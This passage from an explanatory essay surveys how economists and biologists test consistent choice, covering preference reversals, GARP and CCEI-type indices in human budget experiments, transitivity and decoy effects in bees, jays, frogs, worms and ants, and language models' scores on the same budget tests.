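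The results have two main interpretations. One is that people have stable preferences, and asking for a price is a biased way to measure them. The other is that people often have no ranking of the bets until someone asks, and then construct a preference from whatever the question draws their attention to. Slovic and Lichtenstein's casino report fits the first interpretation, since it describes pricing strategies that misrepresent a person's "underlying system of values". By 1983, however, they had concluded that no single system of preferences could explain a person's decisions.

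Most reversals involve an overpriced long shot, but this finding cannot show that choices are more accurate than prices. The analysis counts a long shot as overpriced because its price conflicts with a choice between the bet and cash, so it already takes choices as the standard. The finding therefore supports the biased-measurement view less than it seems to, and does not by itself justify ignoring prices and relying on choices.

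There is also evidence that people ignore some features of a bet when they choose. In the experiment with buying prices, Lichtenstein and Slovic compared 49 pairs of bets. When the long shot had the larger possible loss, people chose the safe bet 73% of the time, compared with 34% when the safe bet had the larger loss. The difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher, but this ratio had almost no correlation with their choices (−0.03). Neither choices nor prices gave weight to both losses and winnings, which is difficult to explain if choices reveal a stable ranking and only prices are biased. One participant said that his view of the long shot changed when he priced it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

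A less drastic possibility is that people have preferences, but imprecise ones. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, measured how unsure people were about their choices and valuations. They found that a model of imprecision could predict both the usual reversal and an opposite form that apparently nobody had reported.

The student who named three different prices for the same long shot shows how imprecision could lead to the usual reversal. His safe bet was almost certain to pay 400 points and could not pay more, so its value was fairly clear. The long shot had an expected value of 385 points but could pay 1,600, so if he was unsure what it was worth, he could easily name a price far above 400.

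## How closely does human spending fit a utility function, and whose fits best?

A cycle or a preference reversal shows that someone's choices conflict, but not how seriously. Budget experiments, in which people divide money among goods at changing prices, can measure the severity. The measure is how much the budgets would have to shrink before the choices stopped contradicting each other.

### Purchases that contradict each other

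Suppose apples cost $1 a kilo and rice costs $2, and a shopper with $10 buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 of rice (bundle A). A week later apples cost $2 and rice costs $1, and she spends $10 on 4 kilos of apples and 2 of rice (bundle B).

In the first week, B would have cost her 4 × $1 + 2 × $2 = $8. She bought A when she could afford B, so economists say A is directly revealed preferred to B. She could even have bought B and had $2 left for more food, so if she always likes having more, she must strictly prefer A to B. But in the second week A would have cost 2 × $2 + 4 × $1 = $8, so by the same reasoning she strictly prefers B to A.

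The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out this kind of contradiction, including contradictions that involve longer chains of choices. Suppose someone buys A when she can afford B, B when she can afford C, and C when she can afford D. GARP then requires that she never buy D when A is cheaper.

Anyone who maximizes an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that the converse is also true: if a person's purchases satisfy GARP, some continuous and strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. One way to find it, which Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, set out, is to look for a utility U and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases i and j

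U(i) ≤ U(j) + λ(j) × (cost of bundle i at j's prices − amount spent on j)

Here λ(j) is roughly the utility of an extra dollar at the time of purchase j. For the shopper, the inequalities are U(A) ≤ U(B) − 2λ(B) and U(B) ≤ U(A) − 2λ(A). Each utility would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible. When suitable numbers do exist, they also provide the utility function. The utility of any bundle is the lowest value of the right-hand side across all purchases j.

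### How large is a violation?

Most people violate GARP at least once if they make enough choices, so economists also measure how large the violations are. The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To calculate it, economists shrink every budget by the same proportion, counting only the other bundles the person could still have afforded, until the contradictions disappear. The CCEI is the fraction of the budget that remains. With 90% of her budget, the shopper would have had $9 each week, more than the $8 she needed for the other bundle, so her choices would still contradict each other. With 80%, she would have had exactly $8 and could have been indifferent between A and B, so her CCEI is 0.8.

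The money pump index measures how much a dealer could earn from the contradiction. Suppose a dealer starts with bundle A in stock. In the first week he sells it to the shopper for $10 and buys B on the market for $8. In the second week he sells her B for $10 and buys A back for $8. He ends up with his original stock and a $4 profit, which is 20% of the $20 she spent.

The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of purchases that are consistent with each other. The shopper made two purchases and the analyst has to discard one, so her score is 1/2. The minimum cost index is the lowest total cost of ignoring enough revealed preferences to remove every cycle. Ignoring either of the shopper's revealed preferences costs $2, or 10% of her spending.

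These indices can rank people differently. Suppose a second shopper faces the same prices but buys 3.2 kilos of apples and 3.4 of rice in the first week, and 5 kilos of apples and no rice in the second. Her second bundle would have cost $5 in the first week, and her first would have cost $9.80 in the second.

| Index | First shopper | Second shopper | More consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.98 | Second |
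| Money pump | 20% | 26% | First |
| Houtman-Maks | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tied |
| Minimum cost | 10% | 1% | Second |

The second shopper has a high CCEI because shrinking her budgets by 2% is enough to break one link in the cycle. The index doesn't reflect the other link, where she spent twice as much as she needed to. The CCEI also depends only on a person's worst cycle, so it does not distinguish someone with one bad contradiction from someone with a dozen. The money pump index is usually an average over violations, so adding a trivial violation can improve a person's score. The Houtman-Maks index doesn't measure the money involved, so an error of one cent can count as much as an error of five dollars.

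The choice of index rarely matters much. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculated all four indices for 1,055 people and found an average correlation of 0.81 between them.

### Passing by chance

Someone can also satisfy GARP without having any preferences. If the budget grows but prices stay the same, the budget lines don't cross, so no purchases can violate GARP. Even when the lines cross, as they do for the two shoppers, violations may be unlikely. At those prices, a person violates GARP only if she buys less than 3⅓ kilos of apples when apples are cheap and less than 3⅓ kilos of rice when rice is cheap. If she picks a random point on each budget line, each of these has a one-in-three chance of happening, so she violates GARP one time in nine.

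The economist Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers simulate many random choosers and report the percentage who violate GARP, which is the power of the test. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, report a power of 49% for an earlier study with three goods and seven budgets, and 99% for one with eight goods and 20 budgets. About half of all random choosers would have passed the first test, so a high pass rate there would be weak evidence of coherent preferences.

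Adding goods makes the shopper's problem harder but can make the test easier to pass. In Crawford and Tian's two-budget example, 82% of all possible choices satisfy GARP with two goods and 95% with three. They also prove that this percentage approaches 100 as the number of goods grows, provided the number of purchases stays the same and relative prices keep varying.

In at least one link of every cycle, the person could have afforded a bundle she bought on another occasion, even though prices were higher on average, relative to her budget, than on that occasion. This can happen only if that bundle consists mostly of goods whose prices were not higher relative to her budget. That is quite likely with two goods, but a random shopper choosing among a hundred spreads her money over nearly all of them, so her bundle's cost follows average prices and such a link almost never appears.

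### Sharing and investing

Andreoni and Miller tested whether generosity fits a utility function. They gave 176 economics students tokens to divide between themselves and another, anonymous student. In one round a student had 40 tokens, each worth 30 cents if she kept it and 10 cents if she gave it away. In another the values were reversed. Giving someone a dollar cost her $3 in the first case and 33 cents in the second. Most students faced eight budgets like these, and the rest faced eleven. The experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision for real money.

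Of the 176 students, 158 satisfied GARP. For 14 of the other 18, a tiny change in their choices would have removed every violation, and only three students had a CCEI below 0.95. Among people choosing at random, 78% would have violated GARP with eight budgets and 95% with eleven. Andreoni and Miller also simulated people by drawing each round's choice at random from the real students' choices in that round. Between 76% and 86% of these simulated people violated GARP, so the high pass rate was not simply a result of the students choosing similar amounts.

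Many of the students in *Giving According to GARP* seem to have followed a simple rule. Forty kept everything, 25 always split the money equally, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more from it. Nobody who follows one of these rules exactly can violate GARP, so all 18 violators were among the other 100 students. The remaining 82 in that group passed, which is still far above chance. However, *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game* reports more violations than earlier experimenters had found, and suggests that people deciding how to split money respond too little to prices.

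Economists have also used budgets to study risk. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) had 93 students and staff at Berkeley make 50 choices each. For each choice, participants picked a point on a budget line, which set how their tokens were divided between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and each had a 50% chance. Sixty participants had a CCEI above 0.95, and the average was about 0.95, though Chen and colleagues give it as 0.94. Researchers have since given similar budgets to many other groups of people, and to language models.

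David Ahn and his co-authors (2014) extended the design to three accounts. One had a one-in-three chance of paying out, and the other two had unknown chances that added up to two-thirds. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the results in *Ever since Ellsberg* and found that only 20 of 154 participants satisfied GARP over all 50 choices. The median participant had 10 cycles, and a tenth of participants had more than 100,000, because a few contradictory choices can combine into a huge number of longer cycles.

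The median CCEI score was 0.964, and about nine in ten participants scored above 0.86. So although most people failed the exact test, shrinking their budgets by a few percent would usually have been enough for them to pass.

Pass rates and CCEI scores can only stay the same or fall as an experiment gets longer, because each additional choice can create new cycles but cannot remove old ones. When Chen and colleagues gave people 22 budgets, the average CCEI was 0.967 for the first half and 0.981 for the second, but 0.941 for all 22 together. Scores from experiments with different budgets are therefore hard to compare. The investors made 50 choices and most of Andreoni and Miller's students only eight, so the difference between their pass rates of 13% and 90% does not show that people are more consistent about sharing than about investing. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) cites a 2022 study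 by Nitsch and colleagues, who found the CCEI so sensitive to experimental design that they doubt its value as a stable measure of a person's decision-making.

### What kind of inconsistency is it?

With only two goods, every violation of GARP includes two purchases that directly contradict each other, like the shopper's. With three goods, someone can choose bundle A over B, B over C and C over A without any two purchases contradicting each other. In the three-account experiment, 25 of the 154 participants had longer cycles like this, and all 25 also had direct contradictions. For all but four of the 154, shrinking the budgets enough to remove the direct contradictions also removed every longer cycle.

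Dembo and colleagues interpret the direct contradictions as failures of completeness and the remaining cycles as failures of transitivity. They argue that a person with complete preferences who always buys her favourite affordable bundle cannot contradict herself directly, even if her preferences are cyclic. That is true if she makes no mistakes, but someone with complete and transitive preferences who sometimes clicks on the wrong point would also produce mostly direct contradictions. These results therefore do not show that people were unable to compare the options.

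Choices can satisfy GARP and still be bad. Suppose someone always spends her whole budget on tokens in the blue account, even when it would buy twice as many in the red one. Since both accounts are equally likely to pay, she gives up a 50% chance of a large prize for a 50% chance of a smaller one. Nobody who understands the task should want this, whatever her attitude to risk. Yet her choices fit a utility function that depends only on blue tokens, so her CCEI is 1.

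To detect such choices, economists add a mirror image of each one to the data, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. If the accounts are equally likely to pay, someone who cares only about money should be just as happy with the mirrored choice. In the combined data, the person who always chooses blue also appears to always choose red, so her score falls sharply.

Expected utility is a stricter standard still, and none of the 154 participants met it exactly. Dembo and colleagues also had data on 168 people who knew that all three accounts were equally likely to pay. Most of these people's departure from expected utility had nothing to do with the independence axiom, which many people violate when they choose between gambles. Once the budgets had shrunk enough to remove cycles and dominated choices, they had to shrink further by only about a fifth of that amount to fit expected utility.

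Other theories could improve more on expected utility when the chances were unknown. Some participants put nearly equal amounts in the two accounts with unknown chances, which protected them against not knowing which was more likely to pay. A theory that allows for this caution fits their choices better than expected utility does.

### Who is more consistent?

Students at good universities are probably not typical, so Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 25 two-account budgets to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. The adults' average CCEI was 0.881, lower than at Berkeley even though they had half as many budgets in which to be inconsistent. When the researchers added the mirrored choices, the average fell to 0.733.

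People with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below people with high incomes, and people with low education scored 2.6 points below people with high education. Women scored 2.4 points below men, and older people scored 5.1 points below younger people. Adjusting for who had agreed to take part barely changed these results.

The researchers then compared each household's wealth with the score of whoever managed its finances, controlling for income, education, occupation and family structure. In their main sample of 517 households, a CCEI one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth. Other specifications gave between 15% and 19%. They concluded that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that also affects people's lives outside the laboratory.

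The link remained when the researchers added controls for things that might affect both wealth and consistency, including more flexible controls for income. But the estimate is fairly imprecise. It was significant at the 5% level in the main sample (p = 0.017), but only at the 10% level when they used wealth in euros instead of its logarithm. The link is also only a correlation, and wealth could affect consistency if, for example, people with savings get more practice at dividing money between investments.

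Consistency also varies with age among children. In 2001 William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry had children choose bundles of potato chips and juice boxes from 11 budgets. Andreoni and Miller report that choosing at random would have produced about nine GARP violations on average, but pupils in sixth grade or above (about 11 or older) were largely consistent.

*The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality* (Kim et al., 2018) tests whether schooling itself makes people more consistent. A programme in Malawi gave randomly selected girls a year of financial support for secondary school, which reduced absences and dropping out. Four years later, these girls had higher consistency scores than those who weren't selected. Because the selection was random, family background cannot explain the difference. But the support also left the girls' families with more money,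 which may have raised the scores in ways unrelated to schooling.

The correlation with education does not appear everywhere. Chen and colleagues studied 1,055 frequent customers of a supermarket chain in southern China and found that neither education nor income was significantly related to the CCEI. Their estimates for education were precise enough to make a gap as large as the Dutch one unlikely. Scores on a short intelligence test were not significantly related to the CCEI either, but they did predict how well people avoided dominated choices, such as putting most of their money in the more expensive of two equally likely accounts. Intelligence may therefore help people notice that one option is plainly worse without making their choices much more consistent in other respects.

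### When errors look like preferences

Other researchers have asked whether cognitive ability is related to what people prefer. Burks and colleagues reported in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (2009) that trainee truck drivers with higher cognitive test scores were more patient and more willing to take calculated risks. Dohmen and colleagues found a similar pattern among German adults in *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?* (2010).

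These results could mean that ability shapes people's tastes, or that people with lower scores make more errors. Suppose an experimenter measures risk aversion with ten questions, each a choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of $10. A risk-neutral person values the gamble at $5. If the sure amount is below $5 in eight of the questions and above $5 in the other two, she should take the gamble eight times. If she answers each question wrongly 20% of the time, she will take it 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8 times on average, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that she is somewhat averse to risk.

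Now suppose the sure amount is below $5 in only two questions and above it in eight. Without errors, the same person would take the gamble twice. With errors, she takes it 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.2 times, so she seems to enjoy risk. If people with lower test scores make more errors, they will look more cautious than others on the first list and more reckless on the second, even if everyone has the same attitude to risk.

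*Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson et al., 2016) tested whether people of lower cognitive ability dislike risk more or just choose more randomly. Andersson and colleagues gave a large sample of Danish adults some questions on which random errors would make people look more risk-averse, and others on which errors would make them look less so. People of lower ability appeared more risk-averse on the first set and less risk-averse on the second. They concluded that cognitive ability is related to how randomly people choose, not to how much they dislike risk.

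A list of choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones can have the same problem, so errors might also explain some of the relationship with patience. The objection is weaker against the consistency studies, because the CCEI is meant partly to detect random choice. But errors make it harder to tell whether people with low scores have incoherent preferences or just express coherent ones carelessly.

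### From the laboratory to the supermarket

If consistency is a general ability, people who are consistent in one setting should also be consistent in others. Chen and colleagues tested this with two years of purchase records for 1,055 participants. They calculated how much meat and vegetables each person bought each month and the average prices paid, which gave them 24 budgets per person. They also invited the same people to divide money between two accounts in 22 rounds, with real payments for one in ten participants.

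The average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But a person's two scores were not significantly correlated on any of the four indices.

One possible reason is that investing and buying food are different kinds of decision. To check, the researchers asked another 302 customers to divide money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes, using the same format for all three tasks. They also compared supermarket scores across different foods and different years.

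| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Risk task and supermarket | No significant correlation |
| Risk task and sharing task | 0.41 |
| Risk task and food task | 0.31 |
| Sharing task and food task | 0.25 |
| Supermarket, different foods | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Supermarket, different years | 0.11 to 0.19 |

People who are consistent in one of the experiment's tasks tend to be somewhat more consistent in the others, even when one of the tasks is about food. Chen and colleagues also calculated a correlation of 0.51 between risk and time decisions from the Malawi study's data. Part of this may come from the shared format, because people can use the same rule of thumb in different tasks. About a quarter of participants chose a roughly equal split whenever the two prices were similar. Of those who did this in the risk task, 45% also did it in the sharing task, compared with 20% of everyone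 else.

Supermarket scores from different years barely correlate with each other, so noise may be part of the reason they show no clear correlation with the experimental scores, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason. If both scores were imperfect measures of a single ability, the correlation between them should be roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Taking 0.15 for the supermarket, from the comparison between years, and 0.41 for the experiment, from the risk and sharing tasks, gives √(0.15 × 0.41) ≈ 0.25. This estimate is rough, but a correlation of that size would have been easy to detect with 1,055 people.

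The high supermarket scores are also less impressive than they look. For each person, the researchers shuffled the shares of spending on meat and vegetables between months and recalculated the CCEI thousands of times. In the experiment, 77% of people scored higher with their real choices than with at least 95% of the shuffled ones. In the supermarket only 23% did, so for most shoppers there was little evidence that they responded consistently to prices. However, someone who spends about the same share on meat every month, whatever it costs, would often fail this test. Constant shares fit a utility function perfectly, but shuffling them changes very little.

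Chen and colleagues found that shoppers' preferences in spring also differed from those in autumn and winter, with people favouring vegetables more in spring. But the effect on consistency was tiny. Combining spring and autumn purchases lowered the CCEI by 0.012, compared with 0.009 when the researchers divided the same purchases at random instead of by season.

The lack of correlation is hard to reconcile with the Dutch researchers' claim that the experiment measures an ability that applies across many kinds of decision. But it doesn't contradict the link with wealth, because dividing tokens between risky accounts is much more like managing savings than buying vegetables, and someone could be good at abstract financial problems without being a consistent grocery shopper. Experience may matter more in the supermarket, where people who shopped on ten more days a month had a CCEI about 2.4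 percentage points higher. This could be partly because frequent shoppers' monthly totals are less erratic.

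## Do animals choose consistently?

Biologists infer an animal's preferences from its repeated choices. A bee chooses by landing on one of two artificial flowers, a female frog by hopping towards one of two loudspeakers, and an ant colony by moving into one of two empty nests. With fish, biologists often measure time. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, researchers recorded how long each female spent in front of each of two males.

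One common test of consistency is transitivity. Of 40 female cichlids who compared three males, 36 had transitive preferences. Random choices would have produced about 30, because random choices among three options form a cycle a quarter of the time.

The other common test adds a decoy, a third option worse than the other two. Suppose an animal chooses A over B 40% of the time. A condition called regularity requires that the animal choose A no more than 40% of the time when decoy C is also available. The stricter constant-ratio rule requires that choices of A and B stay in the ratio of 40 to 60, so if the animal chooses C 10% of the time, it must choose A 36% of the time and B 54%.

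Any mixture of rankings satisfies regularity. If A ranks first among the three options in the animal's current ranking, it also ranks above B, so adding C can take choices away from A but cannot give it any. The professor whose nearest meeting place changes from day to day would therefore satisfy regularity, even though her majority choices form a cycle. She could still break the constant-ratio rule, for instance if a new meeting place were next door to an old one and drew most of its visits from the old one.

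### Flowers, raisins and smells

In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), Sharoni Shafir gave 15 bees choices between artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they held. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. Tversky found the same kind of pattern with his gambles. The choices of the other 12 bees were consistent with each flower having a fixed value. A bee choosing at random would produce that loop one time in 16, so chance could account for about one of the three.

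Bateson et al. (2002) cite gray jays as another species that violates transitivity. In a field test, 12 wild jays in Ontario could hop into one of two wire tubes to collect raisins. Each tube held one raisin 28 cm inside, two raisins 42 cm inside, or three raisins 56 cm inside. Going further in presumably felt more dangerous. Each bird made 50 choices for each pair of options. On average, the jays chose one raisin over two 71% of the time and two over three 82% of the time, but one over three only 48% of the time. Perhaps the jays were more willing to accept the extra danger for two extra raisins than for one.

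All 12 jays violated strong stochastic transitivity, but the evidence for cycles is weaker. Only five birds chose three raisins over one more than half the time, which completed a cycle, and none of these five preferences was significant after a correction for testing 12 birds. It is also hard to rule out a mixture of rankings, where each bird ranks the options consistently on any one visit but changes its ranking between visits. The average choice rates give 0.71 + 0.82 − 0.48 = 1.05, close enough to the triangle inequality's limit of 1 that sampling error could explain the excess. One bird was well above the limit, at 0.78 + 1.00 − 0.48 = 1.30, but most of the others may have varied from visit to visit in how much danger they would accept for a raisin.

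The roundworm *C. elegans* shows a clearer cycle. According to *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers concluded that the cycle did not come from pooling worms with different rankings. They traced it to single sensory neurons, in which one smell can change the response to another. However, they had searched many combinations of smells for cycles and then adjusted the doses, so the result does not show how common cycles are in worms. A recent article on methods, *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce in both people and animals.

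### The frog and the third call

Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan tested decoys on female túngara frogs, which choose mates partly by their calls. They played recordings of three artificial calls. As Science News' *Decoy switches frogs’ mating call preference* describes them, call B was the quickest and most attractive, call A was intermediate in speed and tone, and the decoy, call C, was low but slow. In one version of the experiment, all the loudspeakers were on the floor. In the other, the decoy came from the ceiling, where the frogs could hear it but not reach it. Natenzon (2015), in *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”*, tabulates the results:

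| Calls played | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Females |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 37% | 63% | – | 118 |
| A and C | 84% | – | 16% | 90 |
| B and C | – | 69% | 31% | 90 |
| All three | 55% | 28% | 17% | 40 |
| All three, C out of reach | 61% | 39% | – | 79 |

The frogs ranked the calls B, A, C when they heard them in pairs, but most chose A when they heard all three. A's share rose from 37% to 55% or 61%, which violates regularity, so no mixture of rankings can explain it. The evidence is strongest for the ceiling version, because in the floor version the frogs had no significant preference between A and B before the decoy, C, was added (Why Evolution Is True, *Decoy calls unexpectedly change a frog's mate preference*, 2015).

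Natenzon argues that a frog with a single ranking could still choose this way if she is unsure how good each call is. Females chose A over C more reliably than B over C, even though B is the better call. He suggests this is because A and C are more alike and so easier to compare. Suppose a frog has listened briefly and is sure only that A is better than C. Three rankings are possible: B, A, C; A, B, C; and A, C, B. A comes first in two of the three, so she should choose A. Without C, she would have no reason to favour A over B.

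This explanation assumes that frogs treat the calls as a random sample of the males they might meet. It also implies that the decoy should matter less if frogs can listen longer, because they would have better evidence about B. Lea suggested a simpler explanation in UT Austin's *Froggy Went a Courtin'* (2015): when frogs have to choose quickly, they may follow a rule such as avoiding the most extreme option.

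Decoys have less consistent effects in other species. *Context-dependent evaluation of prospective mates in a fish* (Locatello, Poli and Rasotto, 2015) found that only some decoys changed which males female peacock blennies preferred. In *Context‐dependent female preference for multiple ornaments in the bearded reedling*, a third male did not change, on average, how female songbirds chose between the other two. Females with stronger initial preferences changed more, which the researchers interpreted as an effect of context. But if the first test overstated some females' preferences by chance, those preferences would tend to appear weaker in a second test even without a decoy.

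Even an organism without a brain can respond to decoys. *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (Latty and Beekman, 2010) tested a slime mould, a single giant cell that spreads out in search of food. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds chose a good food over a less good one much more often when the researchers added a third food worse than both.

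### Hungry birds

Someone might prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences look cyclic only because her appetite has changed. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) use this example in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* to explain how changes in hunger can make animals' choices look inconsistent in experiments. Experimenters can describe the options to people, but animals have to learn about them by trying them repeatedly. When the options are foods, an animal trained with a rich decoy may be less hungry when it chooses than one trained with a poor decoy.

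The researchers tested this on starlings. The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one. Both options provided half a unit of food per second of delay. The two possible decoys each provided a quarter of a unit per second, but one was large and slow and the other small and quick. Because the birds also waited 60 seconds between trials, the delay made little difference to how much they ate in a session, and the large decoy provided more food overall.

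In the first experiment, the researchers used no decoys and instead gave the birds extra food to match what each decoy would have provided. When they got less extra food, the birds preferred the larger, slower option more strongly (p < 0.01). The researchers then trained six birds with the decoys and found a similar difference, though it was just short of significance (p = 0.06). With another six birds, they used extra food to cancel out the difference between the decoys, and the effect disappeared (p = 0.68).

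The researchers also compared each group's choices with and without the decoy, after the same training, and found no significant difference. With only six animals per group, the experiment can't rule out a modest decoy effect, but it shows that a difference in feeding can look like a decoy effect.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues think hunger could also explain some earlier results. In one study, when researchers added a poorer flower, hummingbirds became more likely to choose the flower with the most energy. The birds chose the poorer flower about 20% of the time, so they probably took in less energy and had more reason to choose the richest flower. In another study, gray jays that had recently hoarded about 25 raisins took more risks for a large reward than jays that had hoarded about 62.

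This objection does not apply to the frogs, which were choosing mates. It is also unlikely to explain the average pattern in the jays' choices between tubes. The experimenter presented the three pairs in all six possible orders, using each order for two birds, so no pair consistently came when the birds had hoarded the most.

Hunger may also change how consistently an animal chooses. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, one monkey's choices between foods such as apple, sweet potato and bread included several cycles when she was full. A full monkey may not care much which food she gets, and weak preferences make cycles more likely.

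### When a cycle brings in more food

Some biologists argue that natural selection could favour cyclic choices. While an animal eats one food, it loses the chance to find another, so the best choice depends on what else is available.

Suppose three foods provide 1, 2 and 3 units of energy and take 1, 2 and 3 minutes to eat. In a rich area, where the animal could get 1.5 units a minute by moving on, it should choose the smaller food from any pair, because each extra minute of eating provides only 1 unit. In a poor area, where moving on would provide only 0.5 units a minute, it should choose the larger food.

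Now suppose the animal finds the small and medium foods together, or the medium and large foods together, only in rich areas, and finds the small and large foods together only in poor areas. The animal will get the most energy over time if it chooses small over medium, medium over large, and large over small.

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) makes this kind of argument with a model in which the foods on offer indicate what will be available soon. An animal that maximizes its rate of food intake can then violate transitivity and respond to irrelevant options. Its preferences over total food are not cyclic, and its choices appear cyclic only when an observer describes each option by its size and eating time and ignores what the pair indicates about future food.

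In most laboratory experiments, the pair of foods on offer does not predict how much food the animal could find elsewhere. To explain cycles in these experiments, biologists have to assume that animals are following rules that work in the wild. This assumption is plausible, but it could explain almost any cycle unless someone measures which foods occur together in the animal's natural habitat.

### Are simpler animals less coherent?

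Simpler animals do not seem to be less coherent as a rule. Ant colonies can be more consistent than the individual ants in them. *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies* (Edwards and Pratt, 2009) tested whether decoys affect how colonies choose between nests. The decoys did not mislead the colonies, according to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*. In later work, summarized in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, single ants were susceptible to decoys but colonies were not.

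This is probably because most ants in a colony visit only one nest, so they never compare nests. Researchers at the University of Bristol describe a rule in which an ant accepts a nest if it is good enough and otherwise keeps looking. Ants that accept a nest recruit others to it, and support grows faster for better nests. A decoy is therefore unlikely to change how any ant judges the other two nests.

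Ant colonies can still change their priorities. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes an experiment with 54 colonies. For a time, 26 could choose nests only by entrance size and 28 only by darkness. ASU News' *ASU scientists discover that ants, like humans, can change their priorities* reports that the colonies then gave more weight to whichever feature had recently been useful. Tests before and after such an experience could therefore give contradictory rankings, even if a colony is consistent at any one time.

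Consistency also depends on how the options differ. The bees, jays and frogs had to weigh one attribute against another. Slime moulds consistently choose the better of two options that differ in only one attribute, according to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of their behaviour. Researchers trained starlings with foods that differed only in delay in one experiment, and only in the chance of a reward in another. In both experiments, the birds' choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, and inferior options did not change their preferences. Bateson (2002) gave starlings three options that differed in how much the number of food pellets varied. The birds' choices did not violate transitivity or regularity, but adding the third option strengthened their preference for their favourite over their second choice, which violates the constant-ratio rule.

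Monkeys can choose consistently when they trade off two goods, as people do in budget experiments. In the experiments behind *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, two macaques chose between bundles containing different amounts of the same two drinks. The researchers treat two bundles as equally good if a monkey is equally likely to choose either, and a series of such bundles traces out an indifference curve. *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys* describes the preferences found in this research as well ordered. Unlike a test of GARP, this method uses no budgets or prices, so the results cannot be compared directly with people's CCEI scores.

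Monkeys and people are also similar when they choose between gambles. In *Risky choice*, three macaques made thousands of choices that tested the independence axiom of expected utility. Changes that should not have mattered seldom reversed the monkeys' preferences but often made them stronger or weaker. These effects were about as frequent and as large as in people. The researchers suggest that reversals may have been rare because the monkeys had so much experience with the gambles. The jays made only 150 choices each, so practice could account for some of the apparent differences between species.

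## Do language models pass economists' tests of consistent choice?

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time, with the same budget problems economists give people. In each round, the model divided 100 points between two goods, and the number of units each point bought changed from round to round. Depending on the task, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each 25-round task 100 times and also tested 347 people from a representative US sample.

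The table shows average CCEI scores, where 1 means no violations of GARP:

| Task | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices inverted | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original format, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in every task. Depending on the task, 81 to 95 of its 100 runs satisfied GARP exactly, whereas 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated it.

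The last two columns show the results after the researchers changed the format. One version stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", with the same budgets. In the other, the model picked from 11 options on the budget line instead of naming its own split. Both changes also made people less consistent, but GPT-3.5's scores fell further. In the risk task, it almost stopped responding to prices when they were written as "Y points = 1 unit".

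Chen and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar formats the model relied on ideas common in its training text, such as "50-50 split" and "all or nothing". This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always followed one such rule would satisfy GARP. To score as low as it did, the model must have switched between rules or made errors.

### Newer models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had average scores between 0.994 and 1.000. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored between 0.953 and 0.994.

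A multiple-choice format no longer made much difference to the larger models, which still scored at least 0.994, but the small models' scores fell to between 0.853 and 0.936. When Wang and colleagues put all 25 questions in one message instead of asking them in turn, the small models' scores fell as low as 0.739, while the larger models still scored at least 0.999. They did not invert the prices, the change that had produced GPT-3.5's lowest score, so their results don't show whether newer models would pass that test.

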